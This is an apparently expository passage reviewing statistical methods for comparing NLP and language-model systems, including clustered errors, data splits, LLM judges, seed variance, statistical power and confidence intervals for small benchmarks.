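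An invented test set has 100 articles with five questions each. The new system gets three questions right that the old one gets wrong in 14 articles, and the reverse happens in 8. The systems do not differ on the other 78 articles. The new system leads by 42 discordant questions to 24, so its accuracy is 3.6 points higher.

| | Questions treated as independent | Clustered by article |
|---|---|---|
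| Standard error of the gain | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Gain in standard errors | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The three discordant questions in an article always favour the same system, so they count as one independent observation. The evidence is therefore 14 wins against 8. The variance is three times what it would be if the questions were independent, so the 500 questions provide about as much information as 167 independent ones.

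Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so each question carried about a ninth of the information of an independent question. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading comprehension in Meta's Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow. These ratios are for single scores. The ratio for one system's gain over another may well be smaller, because subtracting their scores removes the passage difficulty that affects both.

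Resampling tests can apply the same idea by redrawing or swapping whole articles instead of single sentences. If the test set contains at least a few dozen articles, a clustered analysis supports a claim about new articles from the same source, but not about other sources.

### Other divisions of the same corpus

Researchers usually divide a corpus once into training, development and test data, and everyone who later works on the task uses the same "standard split". Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that years of competition on a single split had favoured systems that happened to suit it. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers, published between 2000 and 2018, on the *Wall Street Journal* section of the Penn Treebank. On the standard split they reproduced the published ranking, and McNemar's test was significant for every pair of taggers.

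They then divided the corpus at random 20 times and repeated the comparisons. Most of the ranking stayed the same, except for the Stanford tagger's place above a tagger called LAPOS. Stanford had won on the standard split by 97.35% to 97.22%, a difference of about 170 words out of 129,654. Its lead was significant on only one of the 20 random splits, and on none when they used OntoNotes, a newer annotation of much of the same text. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the improvement was "overfit to the standard split".

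The evidence for that is mixed. They required a p-value below 0.0025 on each random split, to correct for running 20 tests, but below 0.05 on the standard split. The Stanford tagger also scored higher than LAPOS on 18 of the 20 random splits of the Penn Treebank. The splits overlap, so the 20 results are not independent, but they look more like a small real lead than a tie. On OntoNotes, however, LAPOS scored higher on 14 of the 20 splits. One annotator tagged all of OntoNotes, which leaves out some financial news. Which tagger is better therefore seems to depend more on the choice of sentences and the annotator than on the split.

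Gorman and Bedrick recommend that researchers who claim a new best result test on random splits as well as the standard split. Because each random split also changes the training data, this supports a claim about training and testing on other samples of the same corpus. However, retraining for each split takes a lot of computing power. Flair, the only neural tagger among the six, required a large computing grid.

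### New text from similar sources

Random splits also make the task slightly easier. In the standard split of the Penn Treebank, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set. Splitting the sentences at random would divide that article between the training and test sets, so a tagger could learn from some of the article's sentences and be tested on the rest.

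Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied to Gorman and Bedrick on these lines. They scored systems for seven tasks on random splits and on new samples from similar sources, such as another news agency's articles or the following day's tweets. They also tried two deliberately hard ways of splitting the original data. One put the longest sentences in the test set, and the other put in a group of sentences as unlike the training data as possible. For six of the tasks, they report the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system removed:

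| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Most dissimilar sentences | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Recognising which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
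| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, including translation quality estimation. Søgaard and colleagues write that the differences are often above 20 points, but only two of the seven are that large. Even the hard splits overestimated performance in more than half the cases.

Inflated scores would not matter for a comparison if both systems' scores were inflated equally, but the one comparison that Søgaard and colleagues report suggests that they may not be. Removing the final layer from their tagger lowered its result on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930, a significant difference in the other direction. The new text was fairly similar to the Penn Treebank. A simple classifier could tell it from the treebank's development data 69% of the time, compared with 64% for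 the treebank's own test data. But tagging is the one task where, as they acknowledge, differences between annotators could explain the results. The failure of many significant *Wall Street Journal* wins to carry over to the Brown corpus is stronger evidence than this reversal because it comes from many pairs of parsers.

Their remedy is to collect several independent test sets for each task. A researcher can then treat each test set as one item and test whether the new system performs better across them. A significant result supports a claim about other data sets of the same kind. Szymański and Gorman (2020) developed a similar Bayesian method, which uses repeated divisions of several data sets to estimate the probability that one model will outperform another, or that the two are equivalent in practice. Any such method needs a fair number of data sets that represent some wider population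 of data sets.

### Other metrics, shorter sentences and smaller samples

*What's in a p-value in NLP?* (Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues, 2014) compared LAPOS with an earlier version of the Stanford tagger on ten data sets, which ranged from newspaper articles to telephone conversations and tweets. The taggers' overall accuracy differed significantly on three of the ten, and Stanford was more accurate on one of those three. A Wilcoxon test across the ten data sets gave p = 0.14. Researchers can also measure accuracy on words absent from the training data, or accuracy averaged over sentences. A researcher free to choose among the three metrics could report a significant difference on nine of the ten data sets, according to the paper's text, or on eight, according to its table of p-values.

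Restricting the test to short sentences has a similar effect. On emails, LAPOS was significantly better for sentences of fewer than 16 words, but not when the limit was 14 or 22 words. A researcher who chose the limit separately for each data set could find a significant difference on eight of the ten. In a simulation with two identical systems, choosing freely between two unrelated metrics and between two random halves of the data raised the false positive rate from 5% to 16%.

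Søgaard and colleagues also argue that significant results on small samples are often false positives, which vanish as the sample grows, but their evidence for this is less convincing. They drew 100 samples of each size from the emails and compared two parsers by the share of words given both the correct link and the correct label. The difference was significant in 14% of samples containing a tenth of the emails, in 22% of those containing three quarters, and in none containing all of them. But a sample of all the emails is the same set every time, with a p-value of about 0.083, so the difference will almost never be significant. The smaller samples vary, and in some the difference is significant by chance. A p-value of 0.083 also does not show that the parsers are equal. When only the links had to be correct, the same parsers differed on the same emails with p < 0.001.

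The paper's best-known proposal is to lower the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0025. It rests on a formula for the share of significant results that are true:

(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α).

Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and R is the ratio of ideas that improve on the best existing system to ideas that do not. Søgaard and colleagues guess that R is 0.1 and the power is 0.5. With these values, half of all significant results are true at a level of 0.05, 5/6 at 0.01, and 95%, their target, at 0.0025.

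They support the guess for R by arguing that researchers who had to try many more than seven ideas for each positive result would never get to write papers. But one positive result in seven attempts is right only if tests detect every real improvement. With the power of 0.5 that they use, about one attempt in 11 would give a positive result, and half of those results would be false.

A more serious problem is that they keep the power at 0.5 while making the test 20 times stricter. On the same test set, an improvement with a 50% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in a one-sided test has about a 12% chance of reaching p < 0.0025. At that power, about 83% of significant results would be true. Raising that share to 95% would require a significance level of about 0.0001, and the test would then miss 98% of real improvements of that size. A larger test set would be a much better remedy, because it raises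 power without adding false positives.

Søgaard and colleagues stress that their cut-off assumes a perfect metric and unbiased data. Without these, they recommend reporting significance on every available metric and data set. This supports a claim about the metrics and kinds of text included, and makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

### Automatic judges

Exact scoring rules do not work for long, open-ended answers, so many researchers now use a language model to mark each answer correct or incorrect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by two rates. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a system's true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average accept a share

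p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

of its answers. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, this is 0.6θ + 0.3. The judge gives a system with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%. It overrates every system below 75% and underrates every system above.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two systems, their order stays the same, but the measured gain shrinks, here to 60% of its true size, which makes it harder to detect. If the error rates differ between the systems, the judge can create a false difference. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time, but one gives more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge rejects 70% of them and 80% of the other's. The scores will be 66% and 62%. On 5,000 questions, this gap of 4 points is more than four standard errors, so it would be statistically significant even though the systems are equally accurate.

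To correct the bias, Lee and colleagues have people mark a smaller calibration set, estimate q₀ and q₁ from it, and solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in all three estimates. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of θ near the point where the two kinds of error cancel.

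The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the judge above accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, the corrected accuracy is 50%. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with 3 for the raw score. Most of this error comes from the calibration set, so even an unlimited number of judged answers would leave a margin of about 9 points. If people marked 200 test answers without the judge, the margin would be 7 points.

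Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both before it can beat human marking of the same number of answers. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

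The corrected score supports a claim about how people would mark the system's answers to questions like those in the test set. It remains valid if the calibration set contains a different share of correct answers than the test set, which is an advantage over several alternative methods. But it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. Calibrating the judge separately on each system's answers is therefore the safe way to compare two systems.

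### Training the same system again

Retraining most systems would produce slightly different results, because a neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. A significance test over test items compares one trained copy of each method. It can show that one copy is better than the other, but not that its method is better, which is what researchers usually claim.

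Statistical translation systems had the same problem before neural networks took over. Their developers used an optimiser, a partly random search procedure, to set the weights of the system's components. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, ran the optimiser 300 times for each of two Chinese–English systems and 50 times for each of two German–English ones. The better system led by an average of 1.5 BLEU in Chinese and 0.2 in German. They then calculated the p-value that a researcher with only one run of each system would have reported:

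| Runs compared | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring old system, low-scoring new one | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Low-scoring old system, high-scoring new one | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

A paired test compares two systems on the same sentences, which removes much of the noise from the choice of sentences but none from the optimiser. Optimiser noise therefore matters relatively more when comparing two systems than when scoring one. For a single Chinese–English system, the choice of test sentences gave BLEU a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the optimiser only about 0.5. For the German–English systems, the optimiser's standard deviations on the test set were 0.1 and 0.2, so the gain measured from one run of each has a standard deviation of about √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 BLEU. That is as large as the gain itself, and the worse system would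 come out ahead roughly one time in five.

Clark and colleagues recommend at least three runs of each system, and more for subtle improvements. They test the pooled results with approximate randomisation, swapping translations only between runs on the same sentence. With five runs, the p-values for Chinese–English lay between 0.001 and 0.034, so the result was safely significant, but those for German–English still ranged from 0.001 to 0.38. One weakness is that the test gains power as runs accumulate, even though the sentences stay the same. With many runs, it mainly supports a claim about how the two methods would do if rerun on those sentences.

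Neural translation has the same problem. *Statistical significance testing*, a 2020 blog post on machine translation, compared two systems that differed only in their random seeds, and one was significantly better under the paired bootstrap (p = 0.03). This is a single comparison, and the result may be correct, since one system may really translate better, but it would be a mistake to credit the difference to the system's design.

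Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, show how seeds can affect a published ranking. Two groups had built systems that find names in text. Ma and Hovy reported an F1 of 91.21 and claimed a significant improvement on the 90.94 of Lample and colleagues. Reimers and Gurevych reran both systems, changing only the seed:

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
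|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The ranking reversed, and none of the 86 runs reached Ma and Hovy's published score. The best and worst of those runs differed significantly (p < 0.0001, corrected for the number of seeds). Development and test scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.23 for the Lample system, so choosing the run with the best development score would not have solved the problem. That system's best run on the development data scored 90.31 on the test set, and its second best scored 91.00.

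They also trained 1,830 network configurations across five tasks, using two seeds for each configuration. On the name-finding task, the two scores typically differed by 0.38 F1, which is more than the published gap between the two systems. In 5% of cases they differed by more than 1.08. The largest difference was on a related task, where the same network scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with the other.

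Reimers and Gurevych conclude that researchers should compare distributions of scores over many runs. That takes more runs than most papers report. Given the spread they measured, a researcher would need about 25 runs of each system for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.17-point gap between the medians.

### Comparing distributions of scores

Once each system has a set of scores, someone has to decide which set is better. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, object that a comparison of averages ignores how erratic a system is. They also find it too strict to require *stochastic order*, where one system has at least as high a chance as the other of exceeding any given score. Their test for *almost* stochastic order measures how far the data depart from that ideal. With five runs of each system, it works like this:

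1. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Say that system A has 90.4, 90.7, 90.8, 90.9 and 91.0, and system B has 89.9, 90.3, 90.6, 90.8 and 91.2.
2. Subtract B's lowest score from A's lowest, the next from the next, and so on. The differences are +0.5, +0.4, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.2. If the systems have different numbers of runs, compare the scores at matching percentiles.
3. Square the differences and add them up, which gives 0.50.
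4. Divide the part that comes from places where A is behind (0.04) by the total. The result, 0.08, is the violation ratio. It is 0 if A is never behind, 1 if B is never behind, and 0.5 if the two are evenly matched.
5. Resample the runs many times to estimate the standard error of this ratio, and add 1.64 standard errors to the ratio (for a significance level of 0.05). This gives an upper limit.
6. Declare A better if the upper limit is below a threshold, which must be no higher than 0.5.

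On the reruns of the two name-finding systems, the upper limit was 0 in favour of Lample and colleagues' system, a clear win. Dror and colleagues then applied the test to 510 comparisons based on Reimers and Gurevych's data, and every comparison produced a winner. A rule requiring both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation produced a winner in 49% of them.

They present this as evidence of power, but a test that always names a winner should arouse suspicion. They state that the upper limits for "A beats B" and "B beats A" add up to 1, so one system must win unless both limits are exactly 0.5. But their own formula makes the sum 1 plus twice the margin added in step 5, so both limits can exceed 0.5, and with only a few runs they often will. The margin was small in many of the 510 comparisons because those comparisons used hundreds or thousands of scores.

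In their own check, they compared sets of scores with copies of the same scores that had a little random noise added. The results averaged 0.502, and 95% of them lay between 0.396 and 0.631. If values below 0.5 count as a win for one side and values above 0.5 as a win for the other, nearly all these comparisons produce a winner even though the two sides are equal. A threshold of 0.4, which Dror and colleagues also consider, lowers the error rate to about 5%.

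Squaring the differences also gives great weight to rare failed runs. In one comparison, a training technique called variational dropout had a higher mean than no dropout (88.5 against 87.7 F1), a higher median and a higher maximum. But its worst run scored 1.2, and the test clearly favoured no dropout. That is the right choice for someone who can train a system only once, but anyone who can notice a failed run and start again would do better with variational dropout.

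The test supports a claim about future training runs scored on the same test set. Because all the scores come from that set, the result doesn't account for variation across test items. To claim that a method will do better on new text, a researcher must account for variation across both runs and items.

### Models that answer differently each time

Few researchers can retrain a large language model, and they usually want to compare the released models anyway. But these models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026), in *Beyond the Singular*, model a benchmark score on two levels. Each question has its own probability of a correct answer, drawn from a distribution of difficulty, and each attempt is then a random draw with that probability. If the model answers each of n questions K times,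 then in Miller's notation the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n.

Here x is the model's probability of answering a question correctly, Var(x) is how much that probability varies between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts reduce only the second term. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

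Attempts at the same question form a cluster, so counting them as separate items understates the standard error. Under the same assumption, 1,000 questions with ten attempts each give a standard error of 1.0 point, but treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives 0.5. *evalci* warns that allowing for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error and cites Miller, but Miller's threefold figure comes from questions that share a passage. With evenly spread probabilities, repeated sampling would more than triple the standard error only with more than 25 attempts per question.

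Miller advises against trying to remove the noise with less computation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always chooses its most likely next word. On a true-or-false test where the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every question with a probability above one half becomes a certain success and every other question a certain failure. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single random attempt, and more attempts cannot reduce it. The change can also shift the score. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same.

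When a model answers in a single word without reasoning first, a researcher can use the probability it assigns to the correct word as the score, which removes the variation between attempts. Otherwise, the researcher has to reduce that variation by running more attempts, which takes more computing time. *Beyond the Singular* also assumes that questions are independent, which its authors acknowledge may be wrong when several come from the same subject or source.

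### These questions, or questions like them

How much the variation between questions matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a report from the US standards agency NIST. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been included, of which the benchmark's questions are a sample.

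Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are usually both estimated by the average score, but their uncertainties differ. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the attempts vary, so the term Var(x) drops out of the formula above. With 200 questions, ten attempts at each and evenly spread probabilities, the 95% margin of error is 1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.4 for generalised accuracy. More attempts would shrink the margin for benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the margin for generalised accuracy would never fall below 4.0. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as happened on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The common formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalised accuracy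 but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question,

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The abilities are fixed unknown numbers, while the difficulties are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. That mixture of fixed and random quantities gives the method its name. Because many language models answer the same questions, the data show which questions are hard, and this knowledge makes the estimate of each model's ability more precise. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to the plain averages and in many cases narrower confidence intervals.

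The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against the data, and can also use the difficulty estimates to find problems in the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of a question had little relation to the difficulty its writer had assigned.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables of data and the other about spotting invalid logical arguments. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same logic question varied more between attempts. Repeating the questions would therefore do more to make the logic score precise, while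 the table task would benefit more from new questions.

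## Errors from small test sets and many comparisons

When a test set is too small, a significance test will usually miss a real gain, and the gains that do reach significance tend to be overestimates. When researchers run many tests, some will be significant by chance even if no system is better than any other. Researchers can estimate the size of both problems before they run an experiment.

### How many items a comparison needs

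Let q be the share of items that are discordant, d the true gain and n the number of items. The standard error of the gain is about √(q/n), and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an observed gain of 1.96 standard errors. Observed gains scatter around d, so to pass that threshold 80% of the time, d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. That makes 2.80 standard errors in all, and solving d = 2.80 × √(q/n) for n gives

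n = 7.85 × q/d².

Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power, the usual target, takes about 1,570 items if the systems disagree on 8% of them and 7,850 if they disagree on 40%. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items.

Zhu and colleagues note that NLP researchers rarely calculate power, although doing so is good practice in psychology and clinical trials. The values of d and q are unknown before the experiment, so Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest estimating them from development data. They checked this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by comparing 143 leaderboard submissions with the best earlier model. On the development data, 19 submissions had a large enough gain for 80% power. Of those, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test data, compared with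 3 of the other 124.

Calculating statistical power from the observed gain after the experiment adds no information beyond the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, whatever the systems or the test set.

### Why significant gains from small test sets are too large

Suppose two systems disagree on 40% of 1,000 items. The standard error of the gain is then 2 points, and only observed gains of at least 3.9 points are significant. By a normal approximation, the results are as follows:

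| True gain | Power | Average size of a significant difference | Significant results that favour the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 points | 80% | 6.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 3.9 points | 50% | 5.5 points | under 0.1% |
| 2.0 points | 17% | 5.0 points | 1% |
| 1.0 point | 8% | 4.8 points | 9% |

The true gain falls by more than four fifths from the top row to the bottom, but the average significant difference falls by only a quarter. A reader who sees a significant gain of 5 points on this test set has little idea whether the true gain is 5 points or 1. Statisticians call exaggerating the size of a difference a type M (magnitude) error and getting its direction wrong a type S (sign) error.

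Card and colleagues work through a similar case with 500 items, a true gain of 2 points and disagreement on 10% of items. They estimate that the power is about 25% and that significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. Significant results from small test sets are the most likely to mislead, so a significant result doesn't prove that the test set was large enough.

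### Power on standard benchmarks

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain that could be detected with 80% power on the tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, and on SQuAD 2.0. For GLUE, they took the answers of ten strong models and fitted a formula that predicts how often two models agree from their accuracies. They then compared the detectable gains with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result (for SQuAD 2.0, with the average improvement on the leaderboard):

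| Benchmark | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Items | Detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5% | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 92.0% | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 97.2% | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 91.7% | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 97.5% | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 90.7% | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| QQP | 91.0% | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain is well below the smallest gain that a significance test can reliably detect. The best model on WNLI got about eight items wrong, and a new model would have to correct nearly all of them to have a good chance of a significant result. On MRPC, where systems judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a test has about 20% power to detect a gain of 0.63 points, and detecting it reliably would take more than 10,000 items. Card and colleagues suggest that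 researchers enlarge MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

The larger benchmarks look adequate, but the last column probably makes them look better than they are. It averages only results that papers presented as improvements, many of them over models weaker than the current best, so future gains are likely to be smaller.

Most of the papers behind these averages reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated how the tests would have come out. To do this, they used the other comparisons to predict how much the models in each comparison agreed. About 51% of the claimed improvements would have been significant, and only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

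Estimating statistical power for BLEU requires simulation, because BLEU has no scores for individual sentences. Card and colleagues took four pairs of neural English–German systems and measured how much the difference in BLEU changed when they swapped the two translations of a single sentence. They fitted a distribution to these changes, generated artificial test sets from it and ran approximate randomisation on each one. With 2,000 sentences, a typical test set size, approximate randomisation had about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point.

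Their average fitted values imply a standard error of 0.38 BLEU on 2,000 sentences. With that much noise, power for a gain of 0.5 BLEU is only about 26%, and reaching 80% would take some 9,000 sentences. For the older systems that Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied, a gain of 0.37 BLEU was nearly always enough for one-sided significance, which implies a lower standard error of no more than about 0.22. The 75% figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only four comparisons in one translation direction.

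### Human ratings

Studies in which people rate system output are usually much smaller. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading NLP conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three raters for each of 100 items. In about a third of the experiments, the paper did not state how many ratings each item received.

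More ratings per item help only up to a point, for the same reason that more attempts per question do. Raters also differ in how harsh they are and in how strongly they react to a difference in quality. Card and colleagues estimated these sources of variation from several large datasets and used the estimates to simulate experiments. With the variation found in most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

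Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, identify a further loss of power that comes from how ratings are analysed. Ratings are ordinal, meaning that 5 is better than 4 and 4 is better than 3, but the two steps need not be equally large. Most researchers average the ratings as if the steps were equal. An ordinal mixed-effects model instead estimates where raters place the boundaries between scores, while allowing for differences between raters and between items. In Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, such models detected small differences better, especially when ratings varied a lot. This improvement requires no new ratings, but it cannot replace a larger sample.

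### Claims that machines translate as well as people

A test with low power will probably miss a real difference. This usually hurts researchers, who hope for a significant gain, but it helps those who claim that two translators are equally good.

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their Chinese–English systems had reached parity with human translators, and reported at least 1,827 judgements per system. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, re-examined the data and found that these included repeated judgements of the same translations, with only 181 distinct test sentences. Of these, 89 were originally written in English, translated into Chinese by people and translated back by the systems. Such sentences are thought to be unrealistically easy for machines. On them, the best system scored 73.8 out of 100 and the human translation 70.0.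 On the 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation led by 67.1 to 64.8.

The human translation scored higher than the best-scoring machine on 52 of those 92 sentences and lower on 40. The difference is not significant (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.25), but the 95% interval for the human win rate runs from 46% to 67%, so the human translator could be slightly worse than the machine or could win two times out of three.

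If people really produced the better translation 55% of the time, a sign test on 92 sentences would have a power of only about 16%. With q = 1, since every sentence has a winner, and d = 0.10, the gap between 55% and 45%, the formula for n gives 785 sentences. Even with that many, a non-significant result would not establish parity, which would require the whole interval to lie within a region of practical equivalence.

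### How many questions a language-model benchmark needs

Miller recommends that evaluators of language models plan the number of questions in advance and publish, for each pair of models, the difference in score, its paired standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the planning formula is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/d².

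ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' probabilities of answering correctly. The σ² terms are the average variances between attempts at the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts. In one example, Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and both σ² terms to zero. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and Miller advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

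The 1/9 comes from the error in Miller's variance calculation noted earlier. The correct value is 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. Setting the σ² terms to zero has a larger effect, and is right only when the score is the probability a model gives to the correct answer. If each model answers each question once, and difficulty is evenly spread as in Miller's example, each σ² is 1/6 and the requirement rises to about 3,600.

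Real benchmarks usually need fewer questions. If the variance is p(1 − p), which Wang found typical, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,200 questions for models near 50% accuracy and 790 for models near 90%. The recommended 1,000 questions are therefore enough for strong models on a nearly solved benchmark but too few for a hard one.

Attempting each question several times can partly make up for having few questions. Miller calculates that on a benchmark of 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Correcting a small error in the calculation changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

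The formula also assumes independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well researchers can predict the extra variance when questions share a source. If m questions come from each source and the scores of questions from the same source have a correlation ρ, the variance of the overall score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Pilot data from other questions predicted the ratio in spread between such designs almost exactly once Qiu allowed for the limited supply of templates. The effect was smaller in SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks drawn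 at random would.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

Many current benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 questions because experts have to write and check them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list FrontierMath, with about 300 problems in 23 categories; MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions; and the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems. They object to Miller's approach because its intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), and a few dozen right-or-wrong answers may be too few for the normal approximation to be accurate.

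On small test sets, the usual 95% confidence interval fails most obviously when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 correct, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues generated many artificial benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They call such shortfalls "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for this one, since an interval about 10% wider would have reached 95%. But 92.5% is an average, and the shortfall is much larger at some accuracies. The best models often score around 97%, and at that true accuracy the interval on 100 questions contains the true value only about 80% of the time.

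For a single model they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ that satisfies

|observed accuracy − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate value of the model's true accuracy, θ, so it does not shrink to zero width when the model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20, from 76% to 99%. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong) distribution, which gives almost the same range for 19 out of 20.

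Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, which allows for the correlation between the models' answers. It performed best in their simulations, but those simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which gives it an advantage. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones. They set no minimum number of questions for the normal approximation, because the number depends on the case.

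Arawjo tested a wider range of methods in 2026 for evalstats, a software package that chooses a method based on the type of data and the sample size. The package also uses the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. For paired comparisons, Arawjo found that Bonett and Price's interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, which deteriorated above about 125 items. None of the bootstrap intervals for paired right-or-wrong data reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

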